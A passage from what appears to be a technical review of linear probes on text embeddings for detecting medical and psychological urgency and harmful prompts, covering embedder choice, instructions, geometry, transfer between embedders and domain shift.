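of each gap. Here $c$ is −0.8 and the fraction is 0.32. For kinds at right angles it is 0.71. Řeháček and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.40 to 0.60 between their medical and psychological urgency directions, so by this formula a single "urgency" probe would keep 84% to 89% of each gap if the two shifts were equally long. That is a modest loss, although the clinic would no longer know whether to send an ambulance or a psychologist.

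The cosines between pairs also reveal this failure if one looks at their distribution and not only their average. In the two-harms example, the cosine is 1 between pairs of the same kind and −0.8 between pairs of different kinds. The average is 0.1, which could be mistaken for noise, but a histogram would have two separate peaks.

Evidence on real harms comes from language-model activations, and the two main findings seem at first to conflict. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) computed a direction for each risk category and found that these directions differ in every model tested, and differ more in newer models such as Qwen2 and Llama 3. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fitted a probe for each of many kinds of harm and found that the probes' weight vectors lie close to a single line. It then removed these probes' directions from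 the activations and fitted new probes. In every layer, a single axis accounted for at least 84% but less than 95% of the variation among the new weight vectors.

Both findings can hold, since directions can differ measurably and still be close enough to pool. But the second is weaker evidence for a single direction than it looks, because it relies on a singular value decomposition, which ignores which way a vector points along an axis. For the two harms, the horizontal axis accounts for 90% of the variation, but the harms lie at opposite ends of that axis and the pooled direction is at right angles to it. Anyone relying on such a result should also check that the probes for different harms have positive cosines with one another.

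### Grades in order

A probe for a graded attribute must score the middle grade between the extremes. Computing the direction from only the top and bottom grades, as in the oncology study, does not guarantee this.

The psychological-urgency scale is a hard case because its top grade depends on what the patient intends, even if the wording is calm. Let one coordinate stand for words of distress and another for a wish to die. "What are the side effects of radiotherapy?" is at (0, 0), and "I cry every day since the diagnosis and can't cope" is at (0.6, 0). If the top-grade training texts all state the wish calmly, they are at (0, 0.6) and the direction is (0, 1). The crying patient then scores 0, the same as the question about side effects. If the top-grade texts all express distress too, they are at (0.6, 0.6), and the crying patient scores 0.42 and the top grade 0.85, which is the intended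 order. But a patient who calmly writes "I no longer want to live" also scores 0.42. Where the middle grade falls therefore depends on the mix of training texts in the top grade.

The lower step seems to have worked in practice. The psychological-urgency probe scored well on real queries almost entirely because it separated grade 0 from grade 1, even though grade 1 was not used to fit its direction. There is no comparable evidence for the upper step on real messages.

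Ranking items along a line between two extremes is common practice with word embeddings. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) describes the usual method. To rank words by danger, one builds an axis from "dangerous" and "unsafe" at one end and "safe" and "harmless" at the other, then projects all other words onto it. The paper also describes pairwise order consistency, the share of test pairs that the axis puts in the right order, which suits graded risk. Computing it separately for grades 0 and 1 and for grades 1 and 2 shows which grades the axis orders poorly, which a single kappa can hide.

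Theory suggests that a middle value can lie off the line between two extremes without changing the order along it. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) analyses a model in which an attribute of a word can be negative, neutral or positive. Neutral words project to the midpoint between negative and positive words, but they also differ from both along a weaker, perpendicular axis. A probe built from the negative and positive words ranks all three values correctly but ignores any information on that axis. Mild urgency is not a neutral point between two opposites, so this is only an analogy.

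*On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) found that linear models on frozen image embeddings predicted graded attributes nearly as well as neural networks did, so most of the information about order was available along a single direction. Those linear models learned from the whole range of values, however, and a direction fitted only to the extremes could be worse.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

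The noise premise covers both fitting and scoring. For fitting, it requires everything other than the attribute to have the same average in both classes. *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves a sufficient condition for this in language-model activations. If a flat boundary separates the classes along one of the main axes of variation, and each class is symmetric about that axis, deviations from the axis cancel in each mean. Both means then lie on the axis, so their difference is exactly perpendicular to the boundary.

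Real text breaks the symmetry systematically. For example, if the classes differ in source or language, a larger sample only makes the estimate of the wrong difference more precise. Linear erasure can remove such a confounder, but Fan and colleagues note that it requires a label for every document. Erasing the source did not improve retrieval in a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each. Patients' messages are likely to resemble that case, since an operator rarely has labels for a message's author or style, and most writers contribute only a few messages.

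*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) examines methods that don't need confounder labels. One established approach deletes the directions in which embeddings vary most, assuming they carry nuisance information. The paper considers separately how well the deleted directions align with the confounder, whether deletion helps, and how much meaning is lost. The loss of meaning matters for a risk probe because an attribute that depends partly on topic may lie along the deleted directions.

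Scoring a new message is harder than estimating the direction. Averaging over many texts removes most of the variation in topic and wording from the direction, but a single message's embedding still contains it. How much this variation disturbs the score depends on how it is spread across dimensions. If texts have an average cosine similarity of 0.5, their total variance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, that gives a standard deviation of about 0.011 along any one direction, so a gap of 0.1 between the classes would separate them almost perfectly. If the variation occupies only 50 dimensions and the probe's direction lies among them, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the AUROC for the same gap is 0.76. Embeddings tend to be closer to the second case than their number of dimensions suggests, and the covariance correction of discriminant analysis helps in that case.

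### Straight lines on a sphere

Subtracting one point on a sphere from another gives a vector that passes through the sphere's interior rather than along its surface. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, argue that this may explain why linear methods generalise poorly, and propose treating a change of meaning as a rotation along the surface.

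Their method starts with a neutral sentence's embedding $n$ and that of its changed version $v$, such as the same sentence negated. It first computes the arrow that points from $n$ towards $v$ along the surface,

$$\log_n(v) = \theta\,\frac{v - (n\cdot v)\,n}{\lVert v - (n\cdot v)\,n\rVert}, \qquad \theta = \arccos(n\cdot v).$$

For the treatment pair, $n$ = (1, 0, 0) and $v$ = (0.8, 0, 0.6), so the angle is 0.64 radians and the arrow is (0, 0, 0.64). The arrow is tangent to the sphere at $n$, and arrows from different sentences lie in different planes. The method therefore rotates each $n$ to one fixed point, turning its arrow with it, and averages the arrows. To predict the negated version of a new sentence, it rotates the average arrow back to that sentence's embedding and follows it along the surface.

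Freenor and Alvarez tested the method on three embedders in seven languages, using 1,000 sentence pairs written by GPT-4.5 for each change in each language. They measured the cosine between the predicted and actual embeddings of held-out sentences. The mean cosine was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality (turning "P" into "if P") and 0.762 for politeness, whose scores varied the most.

The comparison includes two simpler methods. The first averages the difference vectors without rotating them to a common point, which gives a mean difference vector. The second, Procrustes alignment, fits one rotation to the whole space. The scores below are on two English datasets, BLiMP for grammar and SICK for meaning.

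| | BLiMP | SICK |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation method | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Mean difference vector | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.99 | 0.67 |

The rotation method and the mean difference vector perform almost equally well, so the extra rotation to a common point adds little. This doesn't show that plain subtraction would do as well, because the mean difference vector here also follows the surface. The paper's conclusion that linear methods do worse is based on Procrustes alignment, which is very different from a difference in class means.

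The scores also measure how well the method predicts an embedding, not how well it detects risk. A sentence's embedding usually resembles that of its negation, so a method that predicted no change could score well. It would score 0.8 in the four-message example. The method being scored also needs the neutral sentence as a starting point, but a detector receives only a single message, without its neutral version.

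A detector could use one fixed starting point for all messages, such as the calm mean scaled to length 1. A message's surface-based score is then its plain dot product with the average arrow, multiplied by $\theta/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the message's angle from the starting point. The multiplier is 1.05 at 30 degrees and 1.21 at 60 degrees, so the ranking of messages would change little. The length of the shift also hardly changes, since the two treatment messages are 0.63 apart in a straight line and 0.64 apart along the surface.

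The curvature affects the direction slightly. In the four-message example, both pairs' arrows are (0, 0, 0.64), so they point only along urgency, while plain subtraction gives a direction 13 degrees away. For steering, even that difference can disappear. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) proves that adding a mean-difference vector to a language model's activation and then restoring the activation's original length is exactly equivalent to a rotation, if the amount added is chosen to reach the same score.

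There is also a positive argument for straight lines. The standard bell-shaped distribution on a sphere is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density depends only on $\kappa\,\mu\cdot z$, where $\mu$ is the class's mean direction and $\kappa$ sets how tightly the class clusters around it. *HYPO* (2024), which trains image classifiers to produce embeddings of this shape, assumes the same $\kappa$ for every class. With two classes, the log-odds that a text is positive are then

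$$\kappa\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot z + \text{constant},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ here have length 1. Equally tight classes have equally long means, so this is the direction of the plain difference in means, and no curved score can beat it. If one class is tighter, the best boundary is still flat, but its direction gives the tighter class's mean more weight than plain subtraction does.

A frozen embedder may not produce classes of this shape, and *MARVEL* (2026) points out that assuming it does means assuming every class has a single centre. The two harms violate that assumption, and would on a flat surface too. So a label that covers several clusters is usually a bigger problem than the sphere.

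*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) raises a more serious objection to using a single direction. It finds that language-model activations follow curved paths, and that the geometry of these paths matches the model's behaviour much better than straight lines do. Steering a model along a straight line can therefore produce states that never normally occur. A detector only has to rank the grades of risk correctly, which it will do if the path always moves forward along the probe's direction. If the path bends back, some higher grades will score below lower ones.

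### What a stronger classifier shows

One way to test whether a single direction is enough is to fit a more flexible classifier to the same vectors and see whether it does better. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, did this with activations from Qwen3-0.6B for 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions, roughly matched for length. At the best layer, the difference in means reached an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.75%, and a logistic regression on all 1,024 coordinates got the same figures. Nabi argues that if several features carried the distinction, the logistic regression would have combined them and done better.

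The task was too easy to show whether the difference-in-means probe or the logistic regression probe was better, since a classifier that only counted words had already reached an AUROC of 0.99. The experiment also did not test whether a single direction is enough, because a two-class logistic regression scores texts along one direction too. It only compared two ways of choosing that direction. Quite different directions could separate the classes almost perfectly. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions averaged 0.85 across layers and fell to about 0.73 in the middle layers, where both AUROCs stayed at or near 1.

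When a stronger linear classifier beats the difference in means on yes/no labels, as logistic regression did on Kadadekar's AI responses, it has found a better single direction. The difference in means usually loses because it ignores noise, and adding a second direction would not necessarily help. In an extreme case from Braun's data, the classes for some behaviours overlapped heavily along the mean-difference line, but discriminant analysis separated them completely. However, he fitted and tested it on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 coordinates, so perfect separation was almost guaranteed and is little evidence of how well it would separate new texts.

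On topic sensitivity, the linear classifier's small advantage may have come from having a separate weight vector for each of the three grades. An operator can test this by fitting an ordinal regression, which learns from all the grades but has only one weight vector and two cut-offs. If the regression matches the classifier, the advantage came from a better single direction, but if it falls short, the grades probably need more than one direction.

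If a neural network does no better than the probe, that is evidence against a strongly curved boundary, but the data may limit what the network can learn. A few hundred texts may be too few to learn a real curve, and no network can learn about a kind of harm that is missing from the training set. Both classifiers may also rely on the same confound. A network that does better than the probe may only have memorised its training texts, so the comparison should use topics that neither classifier saw in training.

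An average over all texts can also hide a failure on a rare kind of harmful message. Suppose the single direction performs at chance on 2% of harmful messages, all of one kind, and ranks the rest above every harmless message. Its AUROC is 0.99, so a perfect network could improve on it by only 0.01. Most evaluators would call that a tie, although at a threshold that lets few harmless messages through, the single direction would miss nearly every message of the rare kind. Measuring recall separately for each kind would reveal the difference, provided the test set has enough examples of each.

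## How much depends on the embedder

A stronger classifier can't recover a distinction that the embedder has lost. If pairs of messages that differ in risk get almost the same vector, and the small remaining difference points in a different direction for each pair, better training texts won't help either. The operator then has to change the embedder or the text that goes into it.

### Prompts that differ by a few words

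In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested eleven embedders on 250 pairs of prompts, one safe and one unsafe. They took 200 pairs from XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, along with unsafe counterparts. For the other 50 pairs, they wrote the unsafe prompts themselves. In one pair, the safe prompt asks for the best way to steal a car in the video game GTA 4, and the unsafe one leaves out the game.

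To make embedders with different typical similarities comparable, Kim and colleagues compared 500 random prompts with 500 others, and used the average similarity $m$ to rescale the similarity $s$ of each pair:

$$s_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{s-m}{1-m}.$$

The squared distance between two normalised embeddings is $2(1-s)$, so the rescaled score is 1 minus the ratio of the pair's squared distance to the average for random pairs. Pairs that differ in context, like the two car questions, had an average rescaled score of 0.59, so their squared distance averaged 41% of that for random pairs. On these pairs, the embedders SBERT-all and ST5-Base had average raw cosines of 0.69 and 0.90, but nearly equal rescaled scores of 0.65 and 0.64.

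The embedders were worst at separating prompts about history, which averaged 0.64. One such pair consists of a question about why Hitler attacked Poland and a question about why he was right to attack it. The embedders did better when the dangerous wording was only a figure of speech (0.36) or when one word had two meanings (0.42). Most of the well-separated pairs differ in subject, while the poorly separated ones share a subject and differ in setting or in the attitude of the person asking. Training for search would produce this pattern, since both questions about Poland match the same pages. There are exceptions, such as pairs that replace the group in a discriminatory question with animals, which differ in subject but still averaged 0.53.

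The choice of embedder mattered too. For the pairs that differ in context, scores ranged from 0.43 for LLM2vec-Mistral, an embedder built from a language model, to 0.65 for SBERT-all. In a second test, GPT-4 changed a few words in each of 939 unsafe prompts to make five safe versions, and the researchers recorded how similar the closest version was to the original. LLM2vec-Mistral again had the lowest average, at 0.57, and the highest was 0.73. In the Sentence-T5 family, the average fell from 0.68 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the largest.

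Those embedders are at least two years old, but newer ones also vary widely. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited software that uses the cosine between an instruction and its rewrite to check whether the meaning has changed. The sentence "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" had a cosine of 0.96 with a version that began with "Administer", and the software let the rewrite pass. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning.

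Reversing an instruction often changes one word, while a faithful paraphrase changes most of them, so raw cosine similarity mostly measures shared wording. Frias therefore wrote four variants of each instruction, with the same or opposite meaning and similar or different wording. With wording matched, the AUROC for separating same from opposite meanings ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across nine configurations of seven embedders, and the configuration in the audited software was at chance. The two strongest embedders reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases that shared as many words with the original. Each task had only ten pairs of each kind, so the ranking of individual embedders is uncertain, but such a wide spread is hard to attribute to noise.

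Size is a poor guide to which embedder will do best. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) made one controlled change to an English text, such as negating it, swapping who did what to whom, or replacing a word with its opposite. They checked whether a translation of the original was closer to the original than to the altered version, where chance is 50%. The Qwen3 embedders with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 69%, 75% and 80%. LaBSE, an older encoder with fewer than 0.6 billion parameters, scored 88%. Part of its lead may come from the test's use of translations, because its developers trained it to match sentences across languages.

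Negation was the easiest change to detect. On one dataset, accuracy was about 16% lower for paragraphs in which one sentence had changed than for single sentences. Detecting one alarming symptom in a patient's long message is a similar problem.

All these experiments compare two whole texts. A probe can still work when the cosine between them is high, if the small difference points the same way in every pair. The results are therefore more useful for shortlisting embedders than for predicting a probe's accuracy.

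### Vectors crowded into one region

The average similarity of random prompts, which Kim and colleagues used for rescaling, is a common measure of anisotropy, the tendency of an embedder's vectors to crowd into one region. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, random pairs would have an average cosine near 0. The average was 0.09 for SBERT-all, 0.13 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, 0.48 for an embedder built from Llama 3, and between 0.64 and 0.72 for the Sentence-T5 models.

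Crowding alone does not harm a difference-in-means probe. For example, we can add a fourth coordinate of $\sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.85$ to each of the four hypothetical messages and multiply the other three coordinates by $\sqrt{0.28} \approx 0.53$ to keep each vector at length 1. The similarity between the two calm questions then rises from 0 to 0.72. The fourth coordinate is the same in both class means, so it cancels in the subtraction and $\hat{w}$ doesn't change. Every score is 0.53 times its old value, so the ranking of the messages stays the same.

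The cut-off does change, with the midpoint falling from 0.146 to 0.077 and the gap between the classes from 0.616 to 0.326. In a real embedder, the shared component is usually not exactly perpendicular to $\hat{w}$, so it also adds a constant to every score. For both reasons, a cut-off chosen for one embedder is not valid for another.

Subtracting the means doesn't fix uneven spread, which often accompanies crowding. Řeháček and colleagues point out that the variance in anisotropic embeddings can concentrate in a few directions, and the difference between two independently sampled classes may then reflect topic. Suppose urgency shifts the embedding by 0.1 along a direction where texts have a standard deviation of 0.01, while topic varies along another direction with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 50 texts per class, chance typically leaves a difference of $0.3\sqrt{2/50} = 0.06$ between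 the class means along the topic direction. The fitted $w$ is then (0.1, 0.06) instead of (0.1, 0).

Because of that 31-degree tilt, every score includes about half of the topic variation. The probe's AUROC is 0.65, although the urgency direction alone would separate the classes almost perfectly. Matched pairs prevent the tilt when the noisy direction is topic. The covariance correction from discriminant analysis would also help if there are enough texts to estimate the covariance.

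### Adding an instruction

Many recent embedders accept an instruction, a short task description placed before the message. Michail and colleagues gave the Qwen3 embedders the instruction "represent every detail of this text". In a decoder embedder, the last token's vector depends on the instruction as well as the message.

If an instruction added the same vector to every embedding, that vector would cancel in the difference in means and the probe would rank the messages in the same order. An instruction can therefore help a probe only by changing how the messages differ, for example by making symptom severity count for more and the name of the drug for less.

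In the Czech oncology study, Řeháček and colleagues fitted the probes from matched pairs with four embedders: the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedder, Microsoft's Harrier-27B, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Google's gemini-embedding-2. They tested each embedder with no instruction, one generic instruction for all three attributes, an instruction describing the attribute in question, and a shorter version of that description that omitted what does not count. The training pairs and the test queries always had the same instruction. OpenAI's embedder doesn't accept instructions, so there are thirteen combinations. The table shows each probe's quadratic-weighted kappa against the oncologists' grades on the real queries.

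| Embedder | Instruction | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency | Topic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| | Generic | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| | Attribute | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| | Attribute, shorter | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Harrier-27B | None | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| | Generic | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| | Attribute | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| | Attribute, shorter | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
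| text-embedding-3-large | None | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| gemini-embedding-2 | None | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| | Generic | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| | Attribute | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| | Attribute, shorter | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

For medical urgency, describing the attribute in the instruction raised kappa in all three embedders that accept instructions, from 0.21–0.34 to 0.61–0.65. The instruction mattered far more than the choice among these embedders. The low kappa without an instruction would have been easy to mistake for evidence that the embeddings lacked information about urgency.

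Psychological urgency shows no such pattern. The generic instruction raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.81 in the Qwen3 embedder and lowered it from 0.62 to 0.09 in Harrier. Kappa depends on both the ranking of the scores and the cut-offs, and the grid doesn't include AUROCs, which depend only on the ranking. The drop in Harrier could therefore mean that the instruction scrambled the ranking, or only that it moved the scores past the cut-offs.

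Instructions mostly hurt detection of topic sensitivity. With Google's embedder, kappa was 0.49 with the generic instruction and 0.26 with the description of the attribute. Řeháček and colleagues suggest that the description suppresses the topic information this attribute depends on.

The best results for the two urgency attributes come from different embedders, so a clinic that wanted both results would have to run two. With only Google's embedder and a separate instruction for each attribute, it would get 0.65 and 0.64 but would have to embed every message twice. A single pass through the Qwen3 embedder with the generic instruction gives 0.81 for psychological urgency but only 0.34 for medical urgency.

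### Picking the best combination

Choosing the best of the thirteen combinations on the test queries inflates the reported scores, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose six combinations are equally good and each measured kappa has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.07. If the errors are independent, the highest measured kappa will exceed the true value by about 0.09 on average (1.27 × 0.07). But all the probes score the same queries, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess is about 0.06.

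Picking the best combination probably had little effect on the medical-urgency result. The six probes whose instruction described the attribute scored between 0.60 and 0.65, with an average of 0.62, so picking the best added about 0.03. The choice matters more for psychological urgency, where the best combination scored 0.81 and the next best scored 0.67. The 20-billion-parameter moderation model scored 0.76 on this attribute, so only the best combination beat it.

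Choosing the combination on a separate set of queries would remove the bias. Řeháček and colleagues already had such a set, since their development split contained 631 queries graded for psychological urgency. Language models had assigned those grades and written the most urgent queries, so the chosen combination might not have been the best one for real patients, but its score on the oncologists' grades would have been a fair test.

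The wording of an instruction matters as well. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, had language models write about 40 short instructions for each of 11 English benchmark tasks, and ran six embedders with all of them. The standard deviation of an embedder's score across wordings was typically 2–6% of its mean score, but reached 30–45% for some tasks. Most of the embedders' published benchmark scores were above the median for plausible wordings. Any of the six could rank first when it was given its best instruction and the others their worst. None had more than 0.6 billion parameters, so larger embedders may be less sensitive. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen estimate that an operator could gain up to 10 percentage points by trying several wordings on development queries. Doing so would also show how much the result depends on the wording.

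### Unsafe Arabic prompts and implicit bias

With thousands of labelled examples, the choice of embedder can matter much less. In *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) trained logistic regression on embeddings of 16,831 Arabic user prompts labelled safe or unsafe. On 2,405 development prompts, accuracy was 0.96 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.94 with an embedder specialised for Arabic. A Gemma 4 language model that they fine-tuned for the task reached 0.95. About 80% of the development prompts were unsafe, so labelling every prompt unsafe would have scored about 0.80.

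AlDahoul and Zaki also chose the regression's penalty on these development prompts, which makes gaps of one or two points hard to interpret. Changing the penalty alone moved accuracy between 0.94 and 0.96 for OpenAI's embedder and between 0.93 and 0.94 for the Arabic one.

The competition's final test set contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, and the best classifier did much worse on it. AlDahoul and Zaki replaced that classifier with a rule that flags a prompt if its average cosine distance to the five nearest unsafe training prompts is below 0.45, which reached an accuracy of 0.85. They kept logistic regression on OpenAI's embeddings for sorting prompts into seven subjects, such as self-harm and fraud. Its accuracy fell from 0.86 on the development prompts to 0.74 on the test prompts, a much larger drop than any difference between the embedders.

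Frozen embeddings did badly on a subtler distinction in *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models*. Language models wrote 903 requests for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes domains. Each mentioned a person's demographic group, either as an incidental administrative detail or in a way that subtly made it relevant to the decision. The classifiers had to tell these two uses apart in requests from a generator not seen in training. Activation probes reached an AUROC of 0.93, a bag-of-words classifier 0.82, and classifiers on frozen embeddings only 0.71 to 0.72.

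The activation probes show that a language model's internal layers represent the distinction linearly. The bag-of-words result shows that word counts alone reveal much of it, at least in machine-written text, and they classified the text better than the embeddings did. Giving the embedder an instruction might have narrowed the gap, as it did for medical urgency. Without the bag-of-words baseline, the embeddings' AUROC of 0.72 could look like a modest success.

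A probe can score low even when the embedding contains the information it needs. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal? (2026)*, a neural network trained to turn embeddings back into text reconstructed 47.4% of health-related instructions from their OpenAI text-embedding-3-small embeddings, exactly except for minor formatting. For an older embedder, GTR-base, the share was 14.8%. Much of a short message's wording can therefore survive in its vector in a form that a single dot product can't detect. A clinic that stores its patients' embeddings should also protect them as carefully as the messages.

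### Why a direction does not fit another embedder

An operator who switches embedders can't reuse the old probe direction. The embeddings often differ in length. For example, the Qwen3 embedder outputs 4,096 numbers and Harrier outputs 5,376. Even when the lengths match, the coordinates are arbitrary, because contrastive training depends only on the similarities between texts, and rotating every embedding in the same way leaves those similarities unchanged. Two embedders could therefore produce identical similarities and still represent urgency along unrelated directions.

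Suppose a second embedder represents the four hypothetical messages as the first does, but orders the coordinates as urgency, treatment, logistics. The old direction, (−0.16, −0.16, 0.97), now mostly measures logistics. The urgent question scores below the calm one in both topics, at 0.68 against 0.97 for logistics and −0.23 against −0.16 for treatment.

If two embedders output vectors of the same length, the software raises no error when a probe built for one is used with the other. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Google's gemini-embedding-2 both output 3,072 numbers. A direction from one would be essentially random in the other, so its cosine with any given embedding would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. With the medical-urgency cut-offs of −0.043 and 0.082, nearly every message would get grade 1, and the probe would no longer distinguish a cough from an emergency.

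### Refitting or mapping

Refitting the direction for a new embedder takes little work if the operator still has the training texts. The grades still apply, so the operator only has to embed the texts again and recompute two averages. Řeháček and colleagues' medical-urgency data, for example, comprised 3,114 short queries. The remaining steps take more work. The best instruction may be different, the cut-offs need new values, and someone has to check the new probe against queries that clinicians have graded. An operator who deleted the messages for privacy and kept only their vectors can't refit the direction.

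The alternative is to learn a translation between the two embedders. The operator embeds the same texts with both and fits a matrix $M$ and a vector $b$ by regression so that

$$z_{\mathrm{old}} \approx M z_{\mathrm{new}} + b.$$

No labels are necessary. Substituting this into the old probe's score gives

$$\hat{w}\cdot z_{\mathrm{old}} \approx (M^\top\hat{w})\cdot z_{\mathrm{new}} + \hat{w}\cdot b,$$

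so $M^\top\hat{w}$ works as a direction for the new embedder, and the constant $\hat{w}\cdot b$ keeps the scores near their old scale. A map fitted the other way, from old to new, would turn the old difference in means into an estimate of the new one, because a linear map of a difference equals the difference of the mapped means. The two procedures give the same direction if the map is a pure rotation, but generally not otherwise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) keeps them apart for language-model activations, with one rule for carrying probes between models and another for carrying steering vectors.

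*Drift-Adapter (2025)* applies the same idea to search databases. After an embedder upgrade, it maps each new query vector into the old embedder's space, so the operator doesn't have to re-embed millions of stored documents.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, trained a linear classifier on one embedder's vectors, then applied it without retraining to another embedder's vectors mapped into the same space. The embedders came from OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Alibaba and the E5 family, and the tasks were classifying sentiment and topic, not detecting risk. When the map was fitted on texts from the task itself, accuracy dropped by less than 3 percentage points in 15 of 16 comparisons and by 5.8 points in the other.

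Accuracy depended heavily on the texts used to fit the map. The table gives the accuracy range, in per cent, over three pairs of embedders when Gorbett and Jana fitted the map on unrelated text, such as Wikipedia articles and film reviews, and when they added 128 texts from the task.

| | Classifier on its own embedder | Map from unrelated text | Unrelated text plus 128 task texts | New classifier from 128 labelled texts |
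|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 92.1–93.4 | 71.4–85.9 | 88.2–89.2 | 86.5–87.1 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.1–99.2 | 53.5–79.6 | 94.1–96.5 | 77.8–93.2 |
| Question types | 95.4–96.6 | 57.6–65.6 | 81.0–87.4 | 77.6–82.8 |
| Inference between sentences | 62.4–77.6 | 44.5–64.0 | 48.9–72.9 | 35.1–61.9 |

In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, mapping one embedder to another with a map fitted on unrelated text lowered performance by 6 to 46 points on the first three tasks. Adding 128 texts from the task recovered much of the loss. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the relationship between two embedders is largely independent of the task. A hospital has plenty of unlabelled queries, so it could fit a map on text very similar to its patients' messages.

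On news topics, mapping was only slightly better than training a new classifier on 128 labelled texts, but on encyclopedia topics it was much better for two of the three pairs. An operator with a few hundred labelled texts may therefore gain little from a map. None of these tasks required a single direction to pick out rare messages at a low false-positive rate, where a small rotation of the direction can change the results a lot.

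Studies of language-model activations support the same conclusion. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a linear map to transfer probes from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model of the same family. Averaged over eight yes/no tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fitted a map on the vectors of 100,000 vocabulary tokens to transfer steering vectors between Llama 3 models of different sizes. Transfer is easier between related models, and a successor trained from the old model's weights may not need a map, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found for probes on harmful requests.

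### When the provider updates the model

Řeháček and colleagues argue against using a language model as a judge partly because its behaviour changes when the provider updates it. A probe on a hosted embedder has the same weakness. Their best medical-urgency probe used Google's embedder, which a hospital can't run on its own machines. With an open-weight embedder such as Qwen3, the hospital can keep using the same version for as long as it likes.

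A provider normally releases a new embedder under a new name, but even a small change to the existing one could shift scores past the cut-offs without causing an error. An operator can detect such changes by storing the embeddings of a few dozen fixed messages and requesting them again every day. If the cosine similarity between any message's old and new embeddings falls noticeably below 1, something has changed, and the probe's scores are unreliable until it is retested.

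A planned retirement of an embedder is easier to handle, as long as the operator acts before the old one goes offline. The operator needs vectors from both embedders for the same texts to fit a map between them and to check, message by message, which patients the new probe would grade differently.

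## Transfer to new datasets, domains and languages

A probe can fail on texts that differ from those used to fit it, even if the embedder stays the same. For example, a cancer centre might fit a direction on queries from its website's search box and then use it on messages to a chatbot, or share it with a hospital in another country. Researchers call any such difference in texts a domain shift.

### What changes and what it does to the scores

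The texts a probe scores can differ from its training texts in several ways. The source changes when someone else collects the texts, in another place or by other rules. The topic changes when a probe fitted on questions about chemotherapy scores questions about surgery. The register changes between the clipped phrases of a search box and the full sentences of an email. The language can change too. Probes for rare risks often face a shift from synthetic to real text, because a language model wrote the positive training examples and people write the incoming messages.

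Shifts in dataset, domain and language tend to occur together, because a new source has its own topics and register. A drop in performance on another dataset therefore rarely shows which shift caused it.

Some shifts only move the scores up or down. Suppose a new channel adds the same vector $\delta$ to every message's embedding, perhaps because its messages are longer or more formal. Ignoring normalisation, each score changes by $\delta\cdot\hat{w}$. In the four-message example, calm texts score −0.16, urgent ones 0.45, and the midpoint is 0.146. With a shift of −0.7, the new channel's calm messages score −0.86 and its urgent ones −0.25. The AUROC within the new channel is still 1, but the old cut-off misses all of its urgent messages. If a nurse sorts both channels in one list, the new channel's urgent messages rank below the old channel's calm ones, and the combined AUROC is 0.75.

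If urgency corresponds to a different embedding direction in the new texts, urgent messages may score no higher than calm ones even within the channel, and moving the cut-off won't fix that. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off drops both in this case and when only the cut-off needs to move, so the drop doesn't show which problem occurred.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

In an ordinary random split, a researcher pools all the labelled texts, fits the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation does this five times, so that each text is used for testing once. Both methods fit and test the probe on texts from the same datasets, so the probe can score higher by recognising a dataset's quirks.

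Leave-one-dataset-out testing shows how well a probe works on a dataset it was not trained on. With ten datasets, the researcher fits ten probes, each on nine of the datasets, and tests each probe on the remaining one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies this method to detectors of harmful prompts. The method comes from machine-learning research on domain shift, where it is called leave-one-domain-out.

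The two tests differ most when each dataset contains only one class. Many public datasets contain only harmful prompts, and others only harmless ones, so any cue that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. Fomin calls such a cue a dataset shortcut. One example is the final full stop in AdvBench's prompts, which Llorente-Saguer removed.

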